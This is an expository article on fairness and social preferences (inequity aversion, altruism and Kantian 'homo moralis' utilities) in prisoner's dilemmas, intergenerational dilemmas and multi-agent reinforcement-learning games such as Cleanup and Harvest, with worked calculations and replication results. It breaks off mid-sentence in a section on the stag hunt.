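# Fairness and Social Preferences in AI Agents: Cooperation in Social Dilemmas and with Future Generations

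## How caring about others' payoffs changes a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Cooperating means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit others, and defecting means declining to do so. Fishing fleets that share a stock and countries that share an atmosphere both face this kind of dilemma. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, largely through small games that people play for money in a laboratory.

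Purely selfish players do badly in these games, and people often do better. A common explanation is that people have social preferences, meaning that they care about others' payoffs, or about how payoffs are shared, as well as about their own payoff. In *Social Preferences*, a review of about three decades of research, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a large majority of people have such preferences.

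AI researchers have taken up the idea because designers can influence what an artificial agent pursues. They can try to build concern for others into its reward, training data or instructions. For example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added a penalty for inequality to the rewards of learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. But designers have to choose a particular preference, and several that all sound decent lead to quite different behaviour in the same game.

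### The standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

The public goods game extends this to a group. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common project whose proceeds everyone shares equally. In the usual version, each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one to the group, so an egoist contributes nothing. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists, and each user is tempted to take a private benefit that depletes it for everybody.

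Researchers use two further games mainly to measure attitudes. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. An egoist would give nothing as dictator and accept any positive offer as responder. Fehr and Charness put the typical transfer in dictator experiments at around 20 percent of the money, and the responder's typical share in ultimatum experiments at roughly 40 percent.

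In these games, a dictator who gives money away pays to raise someone else's payoff, while a responder who rejects a low offer pays to lower the proposer's. Goodwill can explain the gift but not the rejection, which is one reason economists have more than one formula for a social preference.

### One prisoner's dilemma, four players

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they never meet again. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

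An egoist's utility is just its own payoff:

U = own

A player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action for the egoist, meaning that some alternative leaves the egoist better off whatever the others do. Two egoists get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

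In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players it reads:

U = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0)

The weight α (alpha) is the utility a player loses for each unit it is behind another player (disadvantageous inequity). The weight β (beta) is the utility it loses for each unit it is ahead (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is never smaller than β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. For example, a player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. In larger groups, the player compares itself with each of the others, and the formula averages the losses.

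When payoffs are equal, neither penalty applies, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1. An inequity-averse player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 but is also ahead by 5, so its utility is 5 − 5β. It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4. If it cooperates with a defector, it gets 0 and is behind by 5, so its utility is −5α. Since α is never negative, this is worse than the 1 from defecting, and the player never knowingly cooperates with a defector.

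If both players have a β above 0.4, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which each wants to match the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each player expects. To cooperate, a player must be quite confident that the other will too. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 3p − 5(1 − p) from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds 6/7, or about 86 percent. With α at 0.6, the threshold drops to 80 percent. The α term, which one might call envy, makes cooperation harder here because it makes cooperating with a defector worse.

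An altruistic player places a weight w on the other's payoff and 1 − w on its own:

U = (1 − w) · own + w · other

Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the altruist, since both payoffs are 3. Defecting on a cooperator is worth (1 − w) · 5 + w · 0, or 5 − 5w, so the altruist cooperates with a cooperator if w exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth (1 − w) · 0 + w · 5, or 5w, while mutual defection is worth 1, so the altruist cooperates with a defector if w exceeds 0.2.

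Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the altruist's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers the altruist's payoff by only 1 and raises the other player's by 4. A mild altruist, with w between 0.2 and 0.4, will therefore cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. Above 0.4, the altruist cooperates with everyone. This makes it exploitable, meaning that it keeps cooperating with partners who take advantage of it. Paired with an egoist, it gets 0 and the egoist gets 5. At w = 0.5, the altruist still prefers this outcome, which it values at 2.5, to defecting, which it values at 1.

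The fourth player reasons about actions rather than about anyone else's payoff. It gives some weight to the question of what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, called a person with such preferences homo moralis, and derived the type from a model of evolution in which like tends to meet like. The formula, as Alger and Weibull set it out in their 2012 working paper, is:

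U = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the player's own payoff from action x when the other plays y, and π(x, x) is the payoff it would get if the other also played x. The weight κ (kappa) is the "degree of morality". A player with κ = 0 is an egoist, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only as one could will everyone to act. Economists therefore also call such preferences Kantian.

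Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth (1 − κ) · 3 + κ · 3 = 3. Defecting is worth (1 − κ) · 5 + κ · 1 = 5 − 4κ, where the 1 is what the player would get if everyone defected. Cooperating is therefore better if κ exceeds 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth (1 − κ) · 0 + κ · 3 = 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if κ exceeds 1/3. When κ is above 1/2, the universalising player always cooperates, and an egoist can exploit it like the altruist.

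These two thresholds apply when players must either cooperate or defect. Alger and Weibull point out that their utility function is quadratic once players may randomise, and each threshold then becomes a range. Against a player who is sure to cooperate, the universalising player starts to cooperate some of the time at κ = 0.4, cooperates half the time at κ = 0.5, and always cooperates from κ = 2/3. Against a player who is sure to defect, the range runs from κ = 1/4 to κ = 1/2.

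The table lists the utilities. Comparing the first two columns of figures shows what a player does when its partner cooperates, and comparing the last two shows what it does when its partner defects.

| Player | Cooperates with a cooperator | Defects on a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Defects on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse (α, β) | 3 | 5 − 5β | −5α | 1 |
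| Altruistic (w) | 3 | 5 − 5w | 5w | 1 |
| Universalising (κ) | 3 | 5 − 4κ | 3κ | 1 |

The inequity-averse and the altruistic player have the same threshold of 0.4 because their preferences take the same form when they are ahead, with β in place of w. Fehr and Charness write both preferences as a single formula in which the weight on the other's payoff can depend on who is ahead. When behind, the altruist still wants the other to have more, but the inequity-averse player wants the other to have less.

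Altruists and universalisers are harder to tell apart, since both cooperate with everyone once their weights are high enough, but they can respond differently to a change in the reward for mutual cooperation. Suppose this reward rises from 3 to 4 and the partner is certain to defect. The altruist's threshold stays at 0.2, because mutual cooperation is not going to happen. The universaliser's threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because a universaliser cares about what would follow if both cooperated, even when it knows that they won't. Salonia (2025) stresses in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* that a universalising player does not believe that its own choice influences the other player's.

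### What weights people seem to have

To make predictions, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have a β of 0, 30 percent have 0.25, and 40 percent have 0.6, a rough distribution chosen to fit ultimatum experiments. Under this assumption, two strangers drawn at random would both exceed the 0.4 threshold only 16 percent of the time. In a typical four-player public goods game, where each unit contributed returns half a unit to each player, a player needs a β above 0.5 to contribute, and one player below that level is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium. The chance of drawing four players above 0.5 is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.56 percent. Across a dozen sets of experiments with 1,042 subjects, 73 percent contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model implies even more free riding, with contributions collapsing almost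 completely.

In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, which Fehr and Schmidt use as their main test, most subjects contributed close to nothing when they could not punish one another, but roughly 80 percent of the same subjects contributed everything when they could. A high α helps here because people who hate falling behind free riders will pay to lower the free riders' payoffs, which makes their threat to punish believable. In the model, one such person can be enough to keep a whole group of egoists contributing.

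Later estimates of the weights are lower than the prisoner's dilemma above requires. A meta-analysis of 41 articles by Nunnari and Pozzi, which Fehr and Charness report, estimates a mean β of 0.326 and a mean α of 0.533. The weights differ greatly between people and between settings. In games of strategy, where players may see each other as opponents, the mean β is only 0.214.

Van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, combined α, β and κ in one formula that contains all four players above as special cases. They had subjects play 18 small games and state what they expected their opponents to do. In the published version, Van Leeuwen and Alger found that the subjects fall into two or three types, all of which show some Kantian concern along with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both. Lu, Dhanda and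 colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, reprint the human averages (α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10) as a benchmark for language models.

With those averages, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 1 − 0.24 · 5 = 3.4, and cooperating is worth 3. The average subject would still defect, but the gain from defecting falls from 2 points to 0.4, and anyone a little more scrupulous than average would cooperate.

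The raw choices in that experiment also bear on which formula fits people best. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player chose knowing the first player's move. Averaged over six sets of payoffs, second movers cooperated 31 percent of the time after a cooperative move and 6 percent of the time after a defection. In one version, a second mover who faced a defector could give up 5 points to raise the other's payoff from 15 to 90. Any pure altruist with a w above 0.0625 would do so, but only 10 percent of subjects did. Whatever concern people have for strangers seems to mostly disappear when the stranger has just defected, which is close to what inequity aversion predicts and far from what simple altruism predicts.

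### When the players meet again

An egoist can also have a reason to cooperate. Suppose the same two players repeat the game with no fixed end, and each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1, the round after that by δ², and so on. The factor may represent impatience or the chance of another round. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

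Keeping to the rule brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Cooperation and betrayal are both worth 6 when δ is 0.5, but when δ is 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and betrayal is worth 9.

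This route isn't available in a one-shot game, which the same parties play only once, because there is no later round in which to carry out the threat. A known last round creates much the same difficulty. Egoists will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Even with an open-ended future, a discount factor above 0.5 only makes cooperation possible, because two egoists who both defect in every round are also in equilibrium.

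Social preferences can help or hinder cooperation in a repeated game. An inequity-averse player with a β of 0.2 is too selfish to cooperate in a single game, but it values a successful betrayal at 4 rather than 5, so the discount factor it needs to cooperate falls from 0.5 to 1/3. An altruist with a w of 0.3 would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too. It would therefore not want to carry out a threat to defect forever, and a partner who understands this has little to fear from defecting.

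### Cooperation as evidence of a preference

Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, whether they are altruists, universalisers, inequity-averse players who trust each other, or egoists thinking about the next round. Self-play, a test in which copies of one agent fill every position in the game, therefore reveals little about why the agent cooperates.

Fehr and Charness note that, in experiments with people, an expected future benefit or a concern for reputation can produce the same generous behaviour as a social preference, which is why so much of the research relies on anonymous games that subjects play once. In a one-shot public goods experiment by Rege and Telle, which Fehr and Charness describe, contributions averaged 34 percent of the endowment when they stayed private and 68 percent when each subject had to count out the money in front of the group. Subjects presumably gave more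 because others were watching, not because their concern for the others had doubled.

An egoist may cooperate even in a single, unobserved game if the players move in turn. If the second mover is inequity-averse with a β above 0.4, it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. An egoist who moves first then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. It does so because of the second mover's preference, so its choice is not evidence that it cares about the other player's payoff.

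An inequity-averse player can also be mistaken for a selfish one, because they will defect if they expect the other player to defect. Fehr and Charness give a more extreme example, in which two responders who would each reject anything below 40 percent in an ordinary ultimatum game compete for a single offer of 3 percent. If each expects the other to accept, neither can prevent the unequal outcome by refusing, so both accept.

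To infer an agent's preference, one has to vary the payoffs, the partner's behaviour and the agent's expectations, and see which formula fits all the results. Some games cannot distinguish certain preferences. For example, van Leeuwen and colleagues show that no pattern of giving separates altruists from universalisers in a dictator game where the experimenter multiplies the gift and either player could have been drawn as the dictator. If the experimenter triples the gift, an altruist gives everything once w exceeds 1/4, and a universaliser does so once κ exceeds 1/3.

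Lu and colleagues, who fitted the combined formula to a language model's choices, caution that the fitted weights compactly describe the model's behavior but do not recover its "true internal preferences". This caution seems to me to apply to people too, though only in its general form. A fitted weight is a prediction about the next game, and its usefulness depends on how closely that game resembles the ones used to fit it.

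### When the other party is not yet born

In an intergenerational social dilemma, present parties make the decisions and the sacrifices, while later parties gain or lose as a result and cannot respond. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (2025) identifies three features that distinguish intergenerational dilemmas from other social dilemmas.

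In a dilemma between generations, people alive today make the decision and most of the sacrifices, while the benefits go largely to people who come later. Contributors may get nothing back, unlike in an ordinary public goods game, where they get back at least part of what they put in. Cooperation therefore takes a stronger concern for others than it does among contemporaries.

Later generations therefore cannot reciprocate. By the time they benefit, the people who made the sacrifice are gone, and no one can reward or punish them. The threat of permanent defection, which keeps egoists cooperating at a discount factor of 0.5, is unavailable. Hauser allows for an exception where generations overlap. Theoretical work has shown that self-interest can then sustain cooperation under strong assumptions, but an experiment found more limited support for self-interest and suggested a mixture of altruism,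 expected reciprocity and other social preferences.

The remaining feature is scale, because many of these dilemmas, above all climate change, require a very large number of people to cooperate at once. Hauser adds that this is arguably not true of all of them. Researchers have built small laboratory versions, such as the Intergenerational Goods Game, in which successive groups draw on the same pool.

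With one giver and one later recipient, the decision resembles a dictator game with a multiplied gift. Suppose a person can give up 1 unit today so that someone later gains 3. The egoist declines. The altruist gives if 3w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/4. The inequity-averse player's choice depends on who will be richer. If the later person will be much poorer, the gift narrows the gap by 4, and the player gives if β > 1/4. If the later person will be richer anyway, perhaps because the economy has grown, the gift widens a gap that the player already dislikes, so the player never gives under any values of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow.

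The universaliser can imagine a chain of generations that all give, each giving up 1 and receiving 3 from the one before. The universaliser then gives if κ exceeds 1/3. This assumes every generation is in the same position, which is often false. An early generation may have plentiful oil and a late one none. Salonia notes that it is unclear what "behaving in the same way" means when positions are unequal, and suggests that one answer is to imagine the others making an equal sacrifice.

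All of these calculations also assume that the later person belongs to the agent's reference group, the parties whose payoffs enter its social preference. Fehr and Schmidt treat the choice of reference group as an empirical question and, for laboratory games, assume it is the players. An agent built on that assumption could have a w of 0.45 and cooperate with every partner it meets, yet give no weight to anyone who arrives after the game ends.

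## Learning agents penalised for inequality: the Cleanup and Harvest games

Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for people who make one choice and then collect their payoffs. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind adapted it for artificial agents that make a thousand small choices in a row, in a world that their earlier choices have altered. Researchers were still comparing new methods with these agents in 2026. Later work has changed what the agents compare, how they find out what others have earned, and whether they look ahead. It has also found the original method less reliable than the first results suggested.

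In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. It learns its strategy, called a policy, by trial and error over many rounds of play, called episodes, without being shown the right moves.

### Two games about apples

Hughes and colleagues put five such agents into simple video games on a grid. Each agent learns on its own and sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it. It earns points only by eating apples, at one point each.

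Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map supplies the field with water. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40 percent they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody leaves the field and cleans, which pays nothing. (The paper's appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125 times the river's saturation with waste, which would make apples thrive on filth. Presumably the factor should be the share of capacity still free of waste.)

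Harvest is a commons dilemma. The chance that an apple grows back at each step depends on how many other apples lie within two squares: 5 percent with three or more, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Leaving that apple alone keeps the patch alive, but another agent may eat it.

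In both games, agents can also fine each other with a beam. A hit costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

To check that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents under altered rules that forced some of them to cooperate and others to defect. In Harvest, for example, the forced cooperators could not pick apples where few were left. The team then plotted how much an additional agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperated. Both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

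Besides the temptation to defect, these games pose a second difficulty, because selfish behaviour is rewarded immediately while the damage comes later. An agent that strips a patch at step 100 may find nothing to eat at step 700, and trial and error is poor at connecting events that far apart. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. As a result, a learning agent can ruin the orchard even when restraint would have served its own interest.

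### How to tell whether the group is doing well

Hughes and colleagues use three main measures for both games. Collective return is the total reward of all agents, including fines. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone earns the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, and a higher number means the apples lasted longer. For Cleanup, the team also measures how much waste the agents remove.

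High scores for equality and sustainability can be misleading. In a two-player Harvest experiment by Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, purely selfish agents took almost all the apples on the map and still scored 0.99 for equality, because they took nearly equal shares. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes its target from play. The apples last because agents remove their competitors, and the few left can eat freely without exhausting the supply.

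### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

Fehr and Schmidt's formula measures inequality poorly when applied separately at each time step. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another eats one at step 11, they have done equally well, but the formula penalises each of them twice, once for being ahead by 1 and once for being behind by 1. On any step when nobody eats, the formula treats an agent that has eaten many apples and one that has eaten none as equals, because both receive 0.

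Hughes and colleagues fix this by giving every agent a running total that fades, called a smoothed reward or reward trace:

e(now) = γλ · e(one step ago) + r(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ (gamma) is the discount factor the agent applies to future rewards, and λ (lambda) is a further setting that controls how fast the past fades. The agent then learns from a modified reward, in which the formula compares traces instead of single rewards:

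u = r − α · (average amount by which others' traces exceed its own) − β · (average amount by which its own trace exceeds others')

The averages run over all the other agents, and an agent that is not ahead in a given comparison counts as zero.

The paper does not report γ or λ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, used 0.99 and 0.9 when they rebuilt the method, so a trace keeps 89.1 percent of its value at each step and halves about every six steps. With these values, the two agents in the example have traces of 0.891 and 1 at step 11, so the gap is 0.109 instead of 1. The drawback of such a short memory is that an agent that ate a lot a hundred steps ago looks no richer than one that has never eaten, so these agents are averse to inequality in recent income but not in accumulated wealth.

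Each agent must also observe the smoothed reward of every other agent at every step, including agents far outside its window. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but elsewhere it would require something like a public display of everyone's recent rewards.

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values are not on the same scale as human estimates, which average roughly 0.5 for α and 0.3 for β, because a learning agent receives the penalty again at every step until the trace fades.

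### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, five agents penalised for being ahead did much better. Two of them cleaned consistently, so apples grew and the collective return was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for such an agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces more apples for the others to eat.

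This worked only if a large share of the group had the aversion. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Selfish companions can leave them to do the cleaning. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup, since fining a free rider doesn't remove any waste.

In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Aversion to being behind greatly improved both the number of apples eaten and sustainability, even when only one agent in five had it, while aversion to being ahead helped only a little. With an α of 5 and four rivals, an agent loses 1.25 points at every step for each apple that a rival is ahead, so it can soon be worth giving up 1 point to erase a lead of several apples. It fines agents that have been eating too fast, and they learn to eat more slowly.

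Each fine destroys 51 points, as much as the group earns from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the outcome grossly inefficient. The orchard survives, but fines wipe out much of what the group earns from it. The other four agents are still egoists, and they hold back because overeating now gets them fined, much as a single person with a high α can keep a group of egoists contributing in Fehr and Schmidt's model. A designer who looked only at how long the apples lasted could easily conclude that the agents care about each other.

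Three small games in the same paper give better evidence that the modified reward produces a social preference. In these games, two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one, the agent that starts with all the apples can send those it hasn't yet eaten to the other room. Ordinary learners never did so, but agents averse to being ahead often did, although they could only lose apples by it. In another, the agent with fewer apples can destroy the other's remaining apples but gains nothing by it. Agents averse to being behind did so. Neither game allowed retaliation, so avoiding a fine cannot explain the behaviour.

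### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues also trained agents whose inequality penalty was delayed. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion helps by giving agents an early signal that greed is harmful. A greedy agent gets ahead of the others as soon as it eats, long before the river clogs or the patch dies, and the penalty follows immediately. The agent no longer has to discover the link between its greed and a food shortage hundreds of steps later.

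The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, since a penalty that worked only by making greed less profitable overall should still work reasonably well when delayed. It is weaker evidence for the early-warning explanation, because a late penalty fails to warn the agent but may also mislead it by penalising whatever it is doing by then. Whichever explanation is right, the method needs somebody present to compare with when the agent acts greedily, which is a problem if the people who will lose out are not yet born.

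### The argument from payoff lines

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for their results. It considers a large group of N agents, of which x cooperate, and looks only at the short term, when each defector earns d and each cooperator earns a smaller amount c. The average payoff is then d − (d − c) · x/N. A defector with a weight w on being ahead loses w times the difference between its own payoff and this average, which leaves it with

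d − w · (d − c) · x/N

A cooperator is ahead of nobody, so it keeps c. According to the appendix, cooperating is better than defecting for some numbers of cooperators, provided only that w is positive, so cooperation can sustain itself even in the short term.

That condition is too weak. Cooperating is better if c > d − w · (d − c) · x/N, which simplifies to

w · x/N > 1

Cooperation can sustain itself only if w exceeds 1, because x/N cannot. If w is 1.25, cooperation sustains itself once 80 percent of the group cooperates. At 0.05, the paper's best setting, a defector keeps at least 95 percent of its advantage however many others cooperate.

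A weight above 1 is also outside the range economists allow. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), for example, restricts the weight on guilt to values below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt did. Someone with a weight above 1 would throw away their own money just to be less far ahead of others.

The problem is easy to overlook because the appendix swaps the paper's symbols, using α for the weight on being ahead and β for the weight on being behind. A reader who plugs in the main text's α of 5, instead of the correct 0.05, will find that cooperation sustains itself once a fifth of the group cooperates.

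The threshold is much higher than the 0.4 that an inequity-averse player needs in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because each unit given up reduces inequality by less. In that prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and closes a gap of 5. In the payoff-line argument, nobody else gains in the short term, so giving up d − c closes a gap of only d − c.

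The traces make up only part of the difference. An apple stays in the trace after the agent has eaten it, so the agent is penalised for its lead again at each later step. With Demir and colleagues' values, the trace keeps 0.891 of its value per step and the agent discounts the next step by a factor of 0.99, so each penalty counts for about 0.882 of the one before. For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, the penalties for one extra apple add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.882), or about 0.42. This is more than eight times the nominal weight but still well below 1, which would require a λ of about 0.97.

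Hughes and colleagues may have used a λ that high, but it would have created another problem. Once the accumulated weight passes 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more from eating an apple than it gains. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, seem to have run into this problem when they rebuilt the agents for Cleanup. With a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any tuning run. Tuning selected a weight of only 0.03 in groups of three and seven.

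A more likely explanation for the success in Cleanup is that cleaning feeds the others, which the payoff lines leave out. Suppose an agent that is ahead of everyone gives up one apple to clean, and each of the others gains g apples. Its lead over each of them shrinks by 1 + g, so at an accumulated weight of 0.42 the sacrifice is worthwhile once g exceeds about 1.4, even if the agent ignores the extra apples it will later eat itself. In Harvest, an apple left on the ground does little for the others immediately, which would explain why guilt helps less there. All of this is inference, since it uses another team's settings and nobody has tested it directly.

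The appendix makes a companion argument for envy, and its arithmetic is sounder. It assumes that fines fall more heavily on defectors than on cooperators, and a fine of 50 easily outweighs the gain from a few extra apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also assumes that policing emerges. They suggest that it can emerge in Harvest because agents there learn to defect first, which gives envious agents someone to punish.

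### Does it replicate?

The closest replication so far is by Mohamed and colleagues. They used a newer learning algorithm, let every agent see the whole map, and tuned the weights on one set of runs before reporting results from eight new ones. In Cleanup with five agents, the inequity-averse group collected 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for ordinary learners, so the main 2018 result replicated.

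It does not hold at every group size. The table gives the group's total return per episode, with the poorest agent's return in brackets. The last column gives results for a modified agent that has to estimate others' earnings and also looks ahead.

| Agents in Cleanup | Ordinary learners | Inequity-averse, seeing others' rewards | Inequity-averse, estimating and looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 (48) | 820 (216) | 664 (160) |
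| 5 | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| 7 | 313 (5) | 345 (11) | 1,006 (100) |

With seven agents, the original method does no better than ordinary learning, given how much results vary between runs. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because a larger group has more agents that each one can fall behind, but they have not isolated the cause.

Harvest with seven agents went much worse. Ordinary learners earned 211 between them, while the inequity-averse group averaged −1,935, with a 95 percent interval of ±4,576. Only fines can produce a negative score. The average and interval are almost exactly what would result if seven of the eight runs had earned about nothing and one had lost roughly 15,500, so probably most groups hardly ate and one fell into mutual fining. This could start when an agent loses 50 points to a fine and is suddenly far behind everybody. If it minds being behind,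 it has a strong reason to fine the others. When all seven agents are envious, they can keep provoking one another in this way, whereas a single envious agent among four egoists can police them.

The same study includes a control for Harvest in which agents rescale their own rewards and ignore the other agents. This group earned 302, and its poorest agent did better than the poorest agent under any social preference tested. Some of the improvement from adding a social term to a reward may therefore not depend on the term being social.

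Two other teams that used inequity-averse agents as a baseline got weak results. In the two-player Cleanup of Wei and colleagues, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, these agents earned 0.14 per step against 0.12 for egoists, and in Harvest they earned 0.43 against 0.49. Two-player Cleanup is an easy test, though, because one of the two egoists did the cleaning in all ten runs. In Kim and Sycara (2025), *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, groups of four inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup and did poorly in Harvest, although their incomes in Harvest were the most equal of the seven methods compared.

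Neither result is a clean failure to replicate. Kim and Sycara gave some agents permanently better starting positions, and their stated formula compares raw rewards without traces. Wei and colleagues describe their baseline as comparing rewards at the previous time step. If the code matches these descriptions, both teams tested something close to the one-shot formula that the traces were meant to fix.

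### Agents that look ahead

Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents judge inequality by outcomes and don't use predictions. In Cleanup, this makes an agent that has just eaten look better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too.

The modified agents in the last column of the table address this, and they don't need access to other agents' rewards. Each one learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same model to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place, and adds an estimate of what it could expect to earn from that position in future. With five agents, the total return was 40 percent higher than with the original method, and the poorest agent's return more than doubled. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth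 of the cleaning, whereas the 2018 groups relied on two regular cleaners.

The method still requires a lot of information, since during training each agent receives everything the others observe and do. It is also fragile. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the modified agents harvested nothing in Cleanup. The look-ahead caused the failure, because it had to estimate the prospects of an agent in an unfamiliar part of the map and produced gaps that didn't exist. The estimates of others' rewards stayed accurate. Adding the look-ahead to agents that could see everyone's true rewards also cut their harvest from 573 apples to none.

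### When the agents are not alike

A remaining limitation in the 2018 paper is that the designer also has to choose the right number of agents to be averse to being ahead and the right number to be averse to being behind. Hughes and colleagues warn that this choice matters most in games where the players' outcomes are asymmetric.

Demir and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents did better than plain learners in an ordinary Harvest game with ten identical agents. The researchers then made apples worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the other half. The low earners fell behind whatever they did, their penalties grew, and they stopped moving, while the high earners ate the remaining apples.

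A prisoner's dilemma from the same paper illustrates the problem. Payoffs are years in prison, and one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to their sentence in every outcome. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. An inequity-averse agent that compares the raw numbers will treat the betrayal as having left the betrayer worse off than the partner.

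Demir and colleagues therefore measure each agent's trace against the highest and lowest values it has reached so far, and compare these relative positions between agents. They also let agents pass on estimates of how others are doing when they are in view of each other, so no agent needs constant access to every other agent's rewards. With these changes, both types of agent in the unequal Harvest game kept harvesting and fired at each other less.

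The revised method also multiplies each agent's aversion to inequality by a factor specific to that agent, on the principle that agents with more influence over the shared environment should meet a stricter standard. In Harvest, the factor is 4 for agents that earn little per apple and 6 for those that earn a lot. The researchers set these factors by hand and leave it to future work to have the agents learn them.

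## Learning agents rewarded for other agents' gains

A penalty for inequality is zero when all agents earn the same, even if they all earn nothing. Other researchers have instead rewarded learning agents directly for what others earn. The simplest way is to train each agent on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's, with an altruistic weight w on the partner's.

### The fear of hunting alone

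*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this mixture in the stag hunt, where two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. A player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets hurt and loses an amount that the researchers varied, for example 2.

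In the stag hunt, a player whose partner hunts the stag does best to hunt it too, so the game is not strictly a social dilemma. Players who don't cooperate hold back because they fear cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma between two sufficiently inequity-averse players becomes much the same game.

A selfish player who thinks the other will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p exceeds 75 percent. With a w of 0.5, hunting alone is worth 0.5 · (−2) + 0.5 · 1 = −0.5, because the partner at least gets its mushrooms. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, because the partner gets hurt. The player now hunts if

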